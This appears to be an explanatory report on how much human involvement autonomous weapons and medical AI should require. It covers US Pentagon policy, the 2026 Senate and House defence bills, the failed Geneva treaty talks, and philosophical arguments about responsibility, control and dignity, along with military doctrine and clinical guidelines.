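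The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," and that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The paper predates the 2023 version of the directive, which did not change this.

Most of the directive's requirements are procedural. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if machine learning or an update changes how it operates. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists a requirement that people be able to intervene if a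 weapon behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use.

Several kinds of weapon need no such approval. Cyber weapons are exempt, according to CSIS. So are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, which covers the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt, but they may not pick a new target by themselves if they lose their radio link. A drone that lost its link would be allowed to continue towards the tank its pilot had marked, but not to switch to another.

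Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Such a weapon could select and attack a target by itself, and only an instruction to its users keeps an operator in the loop. If a commander lifted that instruction, the weapon's legal category would change without any modification to the weapon.

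The only requirement in the Pentagon's directive that mentions human judgement is also its vaguest. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive defines neither what is appropriate nor who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with the weaker "will", which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. The vague wording lets the Pentagon apply one rule to both a ship's gun and a missile with a range of hundreds of kilometres, which need different kinds of control, but it also makes it very hard for an outsider to prove that anybody has broken the rule.

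### Has the directive changed in 2026?

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An army could meet that definition by auditing a weapon's attacks afterwards and fixing the software, even if no one could stop an individual shot.

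A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version speeded up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. His concern about testing is well founded, because operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft, and shorter tests might have missed this.

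The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

CSIS's July paper *Defining Autonomy* urges the Pentagon to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software. People now apply it mainly to drones and munitions, although a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones makes the more important decision. The proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or commands one. It might still not cover Maven as long as officers approve each target, though elsewhere the paper suggests covering any military software whose actions can lead to a death.

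### The Senate committee's rules

Congress may put some of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, with a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons, whose uses it tells the department to "maximize". It keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment but specifies more of what a system must have:

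- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a method of intervening or ending an operation, and a fail-safe way to take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The bill would come much closer than the directive to requiring a human on the loop. Read literally, it would be hard to reconcile with a munition like the Harpy, which nobody can stop after launch, or with a drone designed to finish its attack after jamming cuts the link. The Pentagon could argue that a human must be able to intervene only while the link works, but supervision would then lapse under the conditions for which armies want autonomy.

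The required records would help investigators, who still can't say publicly what the software contributed in the Minab case. The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give the Army the count of Patriot's misclassifications suggested earlier. The stricter criteria are less reassuring because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the office that would do the testing by two-thirds.

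The text's one outright ban would prevent any autonomous system or AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would give legal force to the principle that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024. The ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to include in a separate bill. A president who ordered a launch from a target list that software drew up would therefore comply.

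Even the bill's longer text doesn't explain what human judgement would look like in practice, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes. An operator with a screen, a stop button and complete records can still approve a target in 20 seconds.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about AI that generates target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The directive would then cover programs such as Maven even when a person approves every strike.

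None of these provisions is law yet. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), the House and the Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December and had not resolved all their differences. No American statute currently bans fully autonomous weapons in general. A contract that lets the Pentagon put an AI model to "any lawful use", the wording at issue in its dispute with Anthropic, could therefore cover use in such weapons, as the Arms Control Association's account of that dispute implies.

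### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. At the review conference in November 2026, most parties wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement.

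JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critic's account of how the text was weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During the last night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then any commitment to a binding result. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument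 with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 both were gone. The final text asks states to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

The main positions differ in how much human involvement they would require. China set out its position in a paper it submitted in 2022. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, set out its own in recommendations it first made in 2021.

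| Who | What they want | What it would mean for human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms | Each state decides how much judgement is appropriate |
| Russia | No new law, because existing law already covers these weapons | No specific requirement |
| China | A ban on weapons that, among other things, act without human control throughout and can't be stopped | Little, since an off switch would take a weapon outside the ban |
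| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | A legal duty, with its content still to be negotiated |
| ICRC | A ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limits on the rest | A person must decide to attack people, and must be able to supervise most other attacks |

Far more states support a treaty than oppose one, though the exact number depends on which states count as supporters. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98, but JURIST describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Either way, the margin is irrelevant because the convention decides by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing a report in the Guardian, says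 that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is defensible in a narrow sense, since the experts must now draft a text rather than only discuss one. But the United States and Russia still have a veto over its contents and over whether it is binding, and Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

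The UN General Assembly is the obvious place to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. It can't impose a treaty, but it votes by majority, so no single state could block the negotiations. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as Canada did in the 1990s. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could require a human in the loop for every attack on a person, but at first it would probably bind few of the armies that are closest to attacking people without one.

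## Is it wrong to leave such decisions to a machine?

The law can permit something that is still wrong, so neither the Pentagon's directive nor the FDA's rules settle whether a machine ought to decide about somebody's life. Philosophers have mostly argued about this question as it applies to weapons. Some of their arguments apply equally to software that reads X-rays, while others apply only to machines that kill people.

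### Who is to blame when no person decided?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an unmanned aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software had reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to charge:

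1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers can't, if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly, or if it has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't, because the weapon chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine can't, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
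5. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. He thinks an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow's argument is about future machines that form and revise their own goals but aren't moral agents who could be held responsible for their actions. They would resemble child soldiers, who make real choices in battle but are too young to bear full blame. He says the argument does not cover the kinds of autonomous weapon that existed in 2007. He compares those to artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place.

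Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to somebody unfit for it is responsible for the result, and so is a commander who launches a machine with poor judgement. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for those responsible throughout the chain of command.

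These replies let us blame somebody, but for recklessness in launching a machine that might massacre prisoners, which is a lesser wrong than ordering the massacre. If the risk was tiny and the commander had good reason to accept it, the launch may not have been wrong at all.

Simpson and Müller accept this consequence and argue that we already live with it. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that met every sensible standard, people may die, but nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used up money needed elsewhere. Likewise, a malaria drug may be worth selling even if it makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. For weapons, regulators would have to set the required reliability, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to respect the conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone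 did their part, there would still be a few deaths, but nobody would be to blame for them.

This answer suits medicine, where a well-tested program will still miss some cancers. It suits war less well at present, because states review their own weapons and no independent regulator sets the standard.

### Blame for the nearest person

Keeping a human in the loop may place responsibility on the wrong person, even though it seems to guarantee that somebody is responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system rather than the operator.

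One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted. The operators made it worse by switching off emergency pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and an indirect reading suggested that there was too much. Managers had also known for weeks about the blockages that started the accident.

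In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and did not charge Uber. There was some reason to blame the driver, who had reportedly been watching a video. But Uber had assigned one person to watch for rare failures, which people do badly even when they try.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same danger for doctors. In one example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but has to accept or reject the advice and answer for the outcome. Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts the effects of each treatment and leaves the doctor and patient to choose together. A doctor who decides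 this way can fairly be held responsible for the decision.

Much of the medical literature still puts the responsibility on the doctor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found 13 papers that did so and only two that pointed out how much software companies and designers now influence the decision.

Elish's point also limits how far a human check can solve Sparrow's problem. Sparrow requires someone who can *justly* be blamed, and an officer who has 20 seconds and no independent information about a target does not meet that requirement, even if their name is on the approval.

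### Must somebody be able to stop the weapon?

Many supporters of meaningful human control want a person to control each individual attack. Wood (2026) calls this a ban in disguise, because it would exclude every weapon that nobody can override after launch. Wood defends such weapons against the charge that they are out of control:

1. People control a tool if they understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and can limit what it does.
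2. A commander can meet both conditions before launch, by choosing the weapon, the time, the area and the kinds of target.
3. Therefore a commander can control, and be responsible for, a weapon that nobody can stop.

In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to distinguish tanks from cars, but it can't distinguish them from bulldozers or tractors. A commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the commander was still in control, just as a soldier controls a grenade thrown into a building from which enemies are firing, even if a civilian turns out to be inside.

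The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a higher standard, requiring a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Wood argues that even a thermostat would fail this standard. It may keep an office cool when a visitor with a medical condition needs warmth, but its owner still controls it and is at fault for forgetting about the visitor.

Wood is right that controlling a weapon is different from being able to stop it. Rademaker and colleagues' definition of meaningful human control, like the Center for a New American Security's, requires informed decisions and a tested weapon but not a way to stop the weapon. The Dutch government insists on meaningful human control of all weapons, but if it adopted this definition, it could field one that nobody could recall.

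Unlike a grenade, however, a munition like the Harpy may attack hours after its launch. Wood accepts that longer delays require more precautions, but precautions cover only situations that someone anticipated. Those in the example would not protect a farmer fleeing at night on a tractor. The defence is therefore strongest for short missions in places with few civilians. It also depends on users acting in good faith, and it does not cover weapons that go on learning after launch. Wood adds that showing autonomous weapons can be under control is not an argument for using them.

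Wood's argument does help to assign blame for the Tornado shootdown. On Wood's account, Patriot was under human control, and the people who set its overly broad criteria share the blame for exercising that control badly, which is fairer than blaming only the crew.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) borrows a model for such limits from medicine, where patients can write down in advance which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would likewise prepare an "advance control directive" for a weapon, with time to think. But the commander's directive lacks the authority of consent that a patient's has, because it concerns other people's bodies.

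Wood is more worried about some software that keeps a person in the loop. A commander who sets a weapon's limits has to think through the whole attack, whereas an officer who receives recommendations may defer to them. Wood calls the first kind of system "will-extending" and the second "will-offloading". If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, using a munition that nobody can stop might involve more human judgement than their approvals did. But this depends on the user, because a commander can also accept a suggested search area without thinking.

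### Would machines do less harm?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known advocate of autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. An army should fight in the way that costs the fewest innocent lives.
2. Machines could one day obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers, because they don't panic, seek revenge or need to shoot first to save themselves.
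3. Armies would then be justified in using them.

The question is simpler in medicine. If doctors miss 10% of cancers and software misses 8%, a hospital that insists on using doctors will miss 200 more cancers for every 10,000 patients who have the disease. Some patients will die because of the hospital's caution, although nobody will be able to identify them.

Simpson and Müller also defend autonomous weapons, but they think a lower death toll is not enough to justify these weapons, because it matters who bears the risk. They build on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

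| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if nobody had acted. Reducing risk unequally also favours one group, but it doesn't raise anyone's risk.

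Simpson and Müller believe that autonomous weapons could reduce risk unequally. The soldiers these weapons replace would face no danger, and enemy civilians would face less than they do from human soldiers. The two accept using such weapons only if the risk to those civilians is lower than in a war fought entirely by people and as low as technology allows.

Under the second condition, a machine can't replace a soldier just because it kills fewer civilians. If a machine whose targets a soldier approves would kill fewer still, the army has to keep the soldier. Arkin's argument therefore shows that the army should use the machine, but not that it should remove the human.

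Safer attacks could also lead to more deaths if they made war easier to start or continue. If civilian deaths per strike fell by 10% but the number of strikes doubled, total civilian deaths would rise by 80%.

Nobody knows whether machines would be safer in war. Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question and cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who takes the opposite view to Arkin. Researchers can answer the question in medicine by following patients for years and counting the missed cancers, as they did in Sweden. It is harder to answer in war, because an army often never learns who was in a building it destroyed.

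Hospitals do, however, risk sacrificing a minority of patients. Nash and colleagues report that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups. Suppose software halves the number of missed cancers for nine-tenths of patients and doubles it for the rest. If both groups started with the same rate of missed cancers, the total would fall by 35%, and a hospital that looked only at the total would consider the software a success. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, radiologists should keep reading the scans of the group for which the software does worse than they do, until it improves.

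A group can also lose out in ways that don't involve worse accuracy. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, questioned 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom said they belonged to a minority or marginalised group. Their concerns included discrimination, not being believed, and exclusion through disability, language or cost. The sample is too small to show how common these concerns are, but an accuracy test would miss such harms.

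### A soldier's case for human judgement

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They had been fighting for 20 hours. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

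Ramos says in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that AI might have prevented the mistake by combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions, but argues that a person should still make the decision to kill. In close combat on the ground, soldiers have to work out what people intend. Somebody at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, and a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that software only compares pixels with learned patterns and that more data will not turn this into judgement. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify.

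The shooting is weak evidence for this conclusion because a trained person made the decision, with several sources in agreement, and still got it wrong. A machine with the same reports might have done no better, but the episode gives no reason to expect it to do worse. The claim that AI can never supply the missing judgement is a prediction, which the essay's examples illustrate but do not test. The sky is not always a simple setting either, since the Patriot system killed three airmen there.

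Ramos is more convincing about the enemy. Unlike tumours, fighters disguise themselves and change their methods to defeat whatever the software has learned. Good results in past battles are therefore a less reliable guide to the next battle than good results on past scans are to new patients. Ramos also immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which illustrates what Sparrow wants from a human decision.

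### Consent and a human opinion

Unlike the targets of a weapon, patients can be asked whether they accept a decision made by software. If patients have the right to refuse care for their own reasons, and many of them care whether a doctor has looked at their scan, hospitals should tell them when software works alone and offer a doctor instead. Nash and colleagues would label reports produced this way as AI-generated, let patients opt out, and tell them who is responsible for the diagnosis.

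The best reply is that hospitals don't ask patients to approve every laboratory machine, and that a radiologist who reads a scan at one patient's request keeps another patient waiting. This is a good reason not to make every patient sign a consent form, but a weaker reason to refuse the few who object. If most patients objected, though, there would be few scans left for the software to read.

Surveys suggest that many would. The Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports a poll of 1,021 British adults, taken in December 2024, in which 80% backed AI in radiology but only 5% backed autonomous AI. The respondents chose the statement closest to their view:

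| View | Share |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% combines the three answers that include AI, so it includes the 5%. The 36% are harder to classify. If they mean that the doctor should check the result before the patient gets it, they want a human in the loop, but if they mean a later check, they would accept something close to the later stages of Utah's prescription pilots.

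Opinions also vary with experience. In the same poll, 40% of respondents were comfortable with AI in healthcare, compared with 76% of those very familiar with AI and 32% of those with a long-term illness, who would encounter the software most often.

Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, surveyed 162 people attending London hospitals for scans. Of these, 78% said AI would be useful in healthcare, and 71% said doctors should be responsible when it is used for medical decisions. Maclean and colleagues interpret the second answer as opposition to autonomous AI. But someone could want a doctor to be responsible for the software without wanting one to check each result. That would put the doctor in the position that Lawton and colleagues fear.

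In a survey of 1,041 patients in Dublin, most would not agree to AI as the only reader of their scans, even if it were quicker and more accurate (Morton, *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader*). Over half wanted hospitals to ask for their written consent. Either these patients value something besides accuracy, or they did not believe that AI would be quicker and more accurate.

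*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, in which 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI and 71.4% preferred hospitals and clinics that use it. None of the questions described here offered a choice between a machine's report today and a doctor's report in a month, though a shortage of radiologists can force that choice on patients.

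### Does a machine's decision wrong the person it kills?

In the London survey, 93% said it was important to be treated as a person and not a number. A doctor or nurse can treat a patient that way while relying on software to read the scan. A person whom an autonomous weapon selects has nobody in that role, and some philosophers consider this a wrong in itself:

1. Respect for human life requires that a person take responsibility for each decision to kill.
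2. An autonomous weapon kills people without anyone having decided that they should die.
3. Therefore it wrongs them, even if the attack is lawful and a soldier would have made the same choice.

Sparrow (2016) develops this argument in *Robots and respect*. A response with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), replies that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is an illusion. Soldiers have long killed people they did not choose. An artillery crew fires at a map reference without knowing who is there, and whoever lays a mine may be hundreds of kilometres away when somebody steps on it.

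Sparrow had already accepted part of this in 2007, when he argued that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Artillery is a harder case for him because he does not condemn it. He could answer that a gun crew decides to attack a particular place at a particular moment. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for ten minutes does nearly the same, so the difference is one of degree.

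A human decision to kill doesn't guarantee respect for the target either. An officer who checks only that a target is male has hardly considered the person's life. And people in a war zone might reasonably care more about reducing their chance of being killed than about whether an attacker respects them.

The dignity argument is therefore too weak to rule out every autonomous weapon. It has some force against weapons that pick out individual people, such as by their faces or movements, because a machine then makes a judgement about someone that Sparrow thinks another person owes them. The ICRC also wants these weapons banned. But the argument is no reason to put a person in charge of each shot Phalanx fires at an incoming missile, or of each normal chest X-ray.

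## How do doctrine and organisational culture shape the choice?

Doctrine is an organisation's official teaching on how to act. NATO says its doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgement in application", so an officer may depart from it but needs a reason. Culture is what an organisation's members take for granted, such as which tasks a competent radiologist or pilot does personally. Either can determine how much a person is involved before anyone compares costs or error rates.

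Breast screening shows how doctrine affects human involvement. European programmes generally have two radiologists read each mammogram, while American clinics generally have one. If software replaced one reader per mammogram for 100,000 women, European radiologists would do 100,000 readings instead of 200,000 and would still see every woman's images. In the United States, no radiologist would see the images. The difference comes from reading practices that predate the software.

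Culture can have a similar effect in armies. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, gives the example of France in 1940. French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that conscripts with little service could carry out an attack, so they dismissed fast armoured warfare and planned to defend. By contrast, Ireland's new army adopted the British model of mechanised forces between the wars, though it could hardly afford them, because the model matched its idea of a professional army.

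Neads and colleagues argue that officers' shared beliefs affect both the benefits an army expects from a new technology and the money and effort needed to adopt it. Officers who expect little from a machine will judge its benefits to be small, and units that feel threatened by it will make reorganising for it harder. Culture may therefore influence a comparison of benefits and resources that is supposed to correct for it.

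### Mission command

Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. Troops who work this way can keep fighting when their radios fail. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that supply lorries can cross. If the lorries cross elsewhere at ten, a good company commander gives up the bridge without asking, because holding it no longer has a purpose. Mission command grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, and the American, British and Australian armies now teach it.

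Supporters of autonomous systems can use this reasoning too. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out tasks that achieve a commander's intent with minimal input. Australian air doctrine already combines centralised command with decentralised execution, so a drone that loses contact with its commander might seem to be in the same position as a lieutenant who does.

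A commander can give an automated system limits, as they would an officer, by setting an area, a time and a class of target and accepting some risk. It is harder to give the system a purpose. A drone ordered to guard a bridge until noon would probably stay there even if the lorries it was protecting had already gone. Language models have narrowed this gap because they can take account of the reason for an order, but in a new situation a commander can still predict the judgement of an officer with the same training better than a model's.

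Unlike a drone, a lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and face a court martial for a reckless decision. Trust between a commander and a lieutenant grows over years of exercises, whereas a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight. Drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake, while lieutenants will make different ones. Delegating to a machine is therefore closer to the older practice of detailed orders, in which the commander has to foresee each situation. Mission command doesn't justify such delegation, though it may be acceptable for a particular weapon.

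British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, a definition used in a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft. No weapon could do that, so Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons, whatever its weapons did after launch. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments.

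Visser concludes that a human in the loop should remain the ultimate decision-maker, "in line with doctrine". The paper takes this conclusion from doctrine, then supports it with three imaginary missions. In one, two F-35 pilots lose contact with headquarters on the way to a target. They assess their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, and decide to continue. Their missiles then refine their own aim. The scenario explains how a person and a machine could divide the work, but it can't show that the person improves the result, because Visser studies integration rather than replacement and never compares the pilots with a machine acting alone.

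### British, NATO and American guidance

Western guidance is less strict about human involvement than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. The table leaves out the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is similarly flexible.

| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| British defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Whether a person must approve each attack or may set limits beforehand |
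| NATO's AI strategy (2021) | Human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | How quickly a person must be able to do so |
| US defence secretary's AI strategy (January 2026) | Contracts that allow "any lawful use" of an AI service | Any limit that the law does not already set |

The British and NATO texts set out principles in addition to the law, while the American strategy tells officials not to accept extra restrictions from suppliers. The American strategy's section on responsible AI promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". All three texts would allow a human on the loop, and the British and American texts could allow less human involvement.

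### China and Russia

Outsiders know much less about Chinese and Russian doctrine. Chinese officers and academics publish many articles on "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up planning and attack, but these articles are not orders. Some Western analysts have suggested that China may remove people from decisions sooner than the United States would, partly because its leaders doubt their own officers. Official Chinese writing criticises commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent or make operational decisions.

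The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that China's culture favours full automation. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which gives it a reason to avoid weapons that act without its supervision. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that the country's own experts seriously doubted that military AI would be reliable enough.

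Russia says people should keep control of weapons but each state should decide how. Its army has traditionally relied on detailed orders and staff calculations, which suits software that plans for a headquarters better than software that acts independently at the front. But its drone units in Ukraine have improvised a lot, and their habits may be a better guide to future weapons than the official texts are.

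### What will officers accept?

Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian. They chose people from both headquarters and fighting units because earlier observers had noticed cultural differences between the two. Several interviewees worried about the growing range, precision and speed of other countries' weapons, which is one of the main arguments for automation. A sample of 18 is enough to show some of the opinions that exist, but too small to show how common each one is.

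Resistance to new technology will not necessarily end when today's senior officers retire. Neads and colleagues review historical research that includes cases of senior officers blocking new technology in the American Civil War and the Second World War. But studies of today's American forces find that junior officers are often too busy learning their jobs to take much interest in innovation, and that well-connected senior reformers have been pivotal to some changes in doctrine.

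In an experiment, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. Each officer read about an AI system, and the systems varied in whether they had human oversight and whether they served battlefield or strategic decisions. Lushenko reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that officers sometimes supported adopting a system they did not trust. In later work, officers' trust depended on the system's technical qualities, its expected effectiveness and how it was regulated.

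These officers volunteered opinions about hypothetical systems, so their answers may not predict what they would do in command. Still, the gap between trust and support suggests that an army may buy a machine because its rivals have one, then find that its troops switch it off or check everything it does.

Soldiers can also care about who shares the danger. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to remotely piloted ones, particularly when friendly troops were in contact with the enemy. A person decides to fire in both cases, so the preference must come from something other than whether a human is in the loop, such as a belief that a pilot overhead sees more or cares more.

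### Clinical guidelines as doctrine

Medicine's nearest counterpart to doctrine is the clinical guideline. A professional body or health agency recommends how to treat a condition, and doctors may depart from the recommendation if they have a reason. Guideline panels normally start by reviewing trials, an advantage armies lack because wars can't be run as trials.

Guidelines can call for less human involvement as well as more. The American Diabetes Association recommends automated insulin delivery as the preferred method for people with type 1 diabetes. In December 2023 England's health guidance body, NICE, recommended such systems for many patients, so a doctor there who insisted on manual dosing for every patient would now be departing from official guidance.

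Britain's practice of having two people read each mammogram has lasted longer. Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the country's screening advisers in 2021 and found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. That was a good reason at the time to keep both readers. Newer software has since had good results in Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, and Britain has set up its own trial with nearly 700,000. This caution protects patients from weak products, but it also keeps a second reader at work when one may no longer be needed.

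### Why do doctors ignore automated advice?

Doctors ignore a lot of automated advice because much of it is useless. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors at American outpatient clinics overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of these overrides appropriate, but the figure varied from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with weak kidneys. Doctors may have got into the habit of dismissing alerts from the allergy warnings, and carried it over to kidney warnings they should have followed.

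Doctors are also reluctant to use AI when they cannot tell how it reached its answer. Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed three radiology departments at an American hospital and reported in 2022 that only the one using AI to look for lung cancer regularly took the output into account. Its radiologists had developed ways to question the result and compare it with their own reading. In the other two, radiologists who disagreed with the software could not find out why it had reached its answer, and mostly went with their own.

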